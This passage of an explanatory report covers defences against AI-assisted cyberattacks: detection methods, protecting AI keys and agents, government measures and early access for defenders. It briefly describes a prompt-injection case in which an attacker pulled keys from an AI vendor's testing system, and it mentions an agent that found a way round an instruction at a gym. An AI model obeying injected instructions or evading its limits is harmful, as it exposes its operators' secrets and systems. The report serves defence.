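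| State operator | Supplier checks; detection of unusual behaviour; plans that assume an intruder is already inside | A patient attacker will probably find a way in eventually | Careful spying can look like ordinary work |

A stolen password isn't enough to get past a strong login check, but the check doesn't help much once an attacker has a working session. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, misused a legitimate sign-in process to get into cloud email accounts, then registered its own devices with the victims' organisations. ShinyHunters' affiliates also created new credentials inside victims' systems so that their access would survive a password reset. After a break-in, an organisation therefore has to change the passwords and check every device and key that can reach its systems.

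Limited access rights reduce the damage an intruder can do. If a hospital receptionist's account opens only the appointment book, someone who steals the password can't use it to copy every patient's record. The NCSC advises higher-risk organisations to go further and give administrators separate computers for their most sensitive work.

Backups let organisations recover destroyed data, even when the attacker, such as JadePuffer, has no way to restore it. The hacktivist GTG-50029 altered a victim's backups, so organisations should keep some copies where an intruder can't reach them and practise restoring from those copies. Backups don't stop a gang from publishing data it has already stolen.

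Supplier checks matter most against states because a well-defended target may have a poorly defended supplier. GTG-20006 pursued Ukrainian officials through companies that ran hotel Wi-Fi, which the officials' ministries did not control. A ministry can at least find out which outside companies can log in to its systems, restrict what they can reach and require them to report break-ins quickly. Criminals also exploit suppliers, and in one case they stole data from about 200 customers of a single software provider.

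Organisations that assume an intruder is already inside divide their networks into separate parts, keep detailed records and rehearse their response. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave similar advice to all organisations in June 2026. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) tells leaders to expect breaches and focus on containing and recovering from them quickly. It also recommends replacing unsupported systems, which are easy targets because nobody repairs them.

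CSIS argues that this approach can work even against very capable AI because many of the most damaging attacks that Claude Mythos Preview built in tests linked several flaws, giving defenders more than one chance to interrupt them. If an attack has five steps and the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one is about 67%. But someone has to respond before the last step, and some AI-assisted criminals now finish within hours.

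### The limits of signature detection

A signature is a pattern that identifies a known malicious program, such as a distinctive piece of its code. Security products compare files with a list of signatures and block any that match. This is fast and causes few false alarms, but it works only after someone has found the program and added its signature to the list.

GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it, which greatly reduces the value of each signature. Suppose a security company takes 24 hours to identify a new version of a tool and send out a signature. If attackers need a week to build a replacement, they have an undetected tool for 24 of every 192 hours, or 12.5% of the time. If an agent can build one in an hour, they have an undetected tool for 24 of every 25 hours, or 96% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and real products don't rely only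 on signatures.)

Some of the group's malware was also meant to stop security updates on the victim's computer, so that new signatures would never arrive. Signatures also can't help against the many intrusions that use a stolen password and no malware. Signatures are still worth having because many criminals use common tools without changing them.

Behaviour-based detection looks for an intruder's actions, which stay the same when the intruder rebuilds a tool. A defender can watch for bulk exports of email, new devices on an account or a computer that suddenly stops receiving security updates. Defenders can also spot AI agents when they work faster than a person would, for example when a receptionist's account opens 500 records in a minute.

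Alarms based on unusual behaviour can also flag honest people. During an emergency, a doctor may log in at three in the morning from a different ward and open many records. Automatically suspending the account could stop a thief within seconds, but it could also lock out the doctor. A hospital might therefore suspend office accounts automatically but have a person check alarms about clinical accounts, accepting a slower response because wrongly suspending those would be more dangerous.

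### Protecting AI keys and agents

AI keys and connected agents give attackers something new to steal from organisations. Anthropic advises organisations to protect both as seriously as the credentials for their main systems, and to buy AI access only through authorised channels.

Organisations should keep API keys in protected storage, never inside a phone app or public code, where thieves continuously search for them. Each application should have its own key, so that the owner can cancel a stolen one without stopping the other applications. Each key should have an expiry date.

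A spending limit reduces the owner's loss but may not prevent an attack. With a limit of $50 a day, a thief who used a stolen key for three weeks could spend at most $1,050. At the Cairn attacker's costs, however, the thief could still pay for about one breach a day. The owner also needs records of use, because a thief's requests can blend in with the owner's, as GTG-50029's did. The owner could compare the provider's bill with its own application's records, since any requests the application didn't send must have come from someone else.

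Agents need protection because they can read untrusted text and act on it. GTG-50020 used malicious instructions to get the keys from an AI vendor's testing system. Better instructions to that system might have made this less likely, but it could not have revealed keys it never held. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates control over what an agent may see from control over what it may do. The book's controls for agents include budgets, automatic cut-offs and records that link each action to the decision behind it.

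If the hospital gives its patients a booking agent, the agent should be able to see free appointments and book one for the patient using it, but not to cancel anyone else's. The booking system itself has to enforce this rule, because an agent may misread an instruction or find a way round it, as Andrew's did at the gym.

### What governments can do about each actor

Prosecution works best against people whom the police can identify and reach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer or to commit another crime during a break-in. This may deter an American student tempted to do more than look. It is less likely to deter someone abroad, because an arrest would depend on another government's help.

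Police can also seize criminal groups' servers, close markets for stolen data and go after the brokers who sell stolen AI keys. These measures can work even if nobody is arrested, because they make crime more expensive. Suppose a thief succeeds in 8% of attempts, each attempt costs $4, and a successful break-in yields data worth $600 that takes $100 worth of effort to sell. The average profit per attempt is 0.08 × $500 − $4 = $36. Doubling the cost of an attempt would reduce this only to $32. If police closed the thief's usual market and selling the data then took $600 worth of effort, the thief would lose an average of $4 per attempt. Now that agents have made break-ins so cheap, disrupting sales may reduce criminals' profits more than raising the cost of break-ins.

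Foreign police mostly can't reach state operators, but other governments can expel diplomats, sanction the agencies or contractors involved, or publicly name those responsible. CSIS warns that all these responses become weaker if AI makes attribution harder. Sanctions also don't remove a state's reasons for spying, and the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals.

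Governments try to make attacks less likely to succeed, which helps even when they don't know who the attacker is. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks inside organisations. It is also planning a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Martin reports that an earlier trial on government networks found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. The government will also consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, which would put pressure on the companies best placed to fix a flaw for everyone.

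The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own their systems, can change them and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. It adds that they will lose this advantage without investment. For example, a hospital that can't afford to replace an old system or monitor its network gains little security from owning them.

### Giving defenders stronger AI first

Developers and governments can try to give defenders capable AI before attackers get it, a policy called differential access. A detailed 2025 proposal set out three versions. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, offer medium-risk ones to vetted users and limit the highest-risk ones to a few defenders. The choice would depend on what the model can do, how safely a defender can use it and how many other people rely on that defender. Existing trusted access schemes resemble the second version,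 and Project Glasswing was closer to the third.

Supporters of giving defenders early access to strong AI models argue that refusing everyone would leave defenders worse off, because some attackers will steal a strong model, build their own or use an open one. Early access is especially valuable to companies whose work protects others. If the maker of a popular program finds a flaw first, it can send a fix to thousands of customers before anyone attacks them.

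This depends on the defenders having a real head start. Australia's cyber agency says it is no longer safe to assume that attackers are many months behind the best models, and that cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries (iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). Reproducing a discovery may be easier than making it, so the cheap models may not be as good as Mythos at finding new flaws. But attackers often need only a known flaw that their victim has not fixed.

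The main objection is that small organisations are left out. Under the 2025 proposal, stronger models generally go to defenders with more security experience, and one of its examples would deny small businesses access to a high-risk system. The NCSC had already warned in May 2025 of a growing divide between organisations that can keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that can't. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that organisations will come to need access to these tools to meet a basic standard of defence, and that Britain must not become dependent on the firms that supply them.

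The proposal would let others use the models on behalf of small organisations. Security companies could protect many clients at once. For the most dangerous models, a tightly controlled operator could run simulated attacks and give each organisation the results without giving it the model. A small hospital would not have to run advanced AI safely itself, but it would still need money for the service and staff to fix the problems the service found.

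The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions such organisations by name. The table summarises its main provisions for defence.

| What the order requires | Deadline | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| CISA must help agencies, state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate" | 30 days | Sets no budget and no number of organisations to help |
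| The Treasury must lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | 30 days | Companies take part voluntarily |
| Officials must check whether existing grants could support advanced AI tools for finding flaws | 30 days | Covers applicants who develop such tools, and promises no new money |
| Agencies must create classified tests to decide which models have advanced cyber abilities, and a framework for early access to those models | 60 days | Developers take part voluntarily, and the order authorises no compulsory licensing |

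Under the voluntary framework, the government could get a model up to 30 days before the developer's other trusted partners, and would help choose which partners get early access. The order doesn't specify how long those partners should have the model before the public does, so it doesn't guarantee a head start for companies that make hospital software. It also doesn't entitle rural hospitals to anything, and all its provisions depend on available funds. The order's phrase "facilitate access" could mean a fully funded service or little more than a list of suppliers.

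Small organisations can get some help without access to advanced AI. The British government recommends Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme covering protection against common attacks, and the NCSC offers free advice and a free Early Warning service, according to techUK, a trade association. A small hospital can also benefit when its software suppliers use strong models to find flaws, provided it installs the fixes. If the maker of a piece of equipment no longer issues updates, the hospital will have to isolate or replace that equipment.
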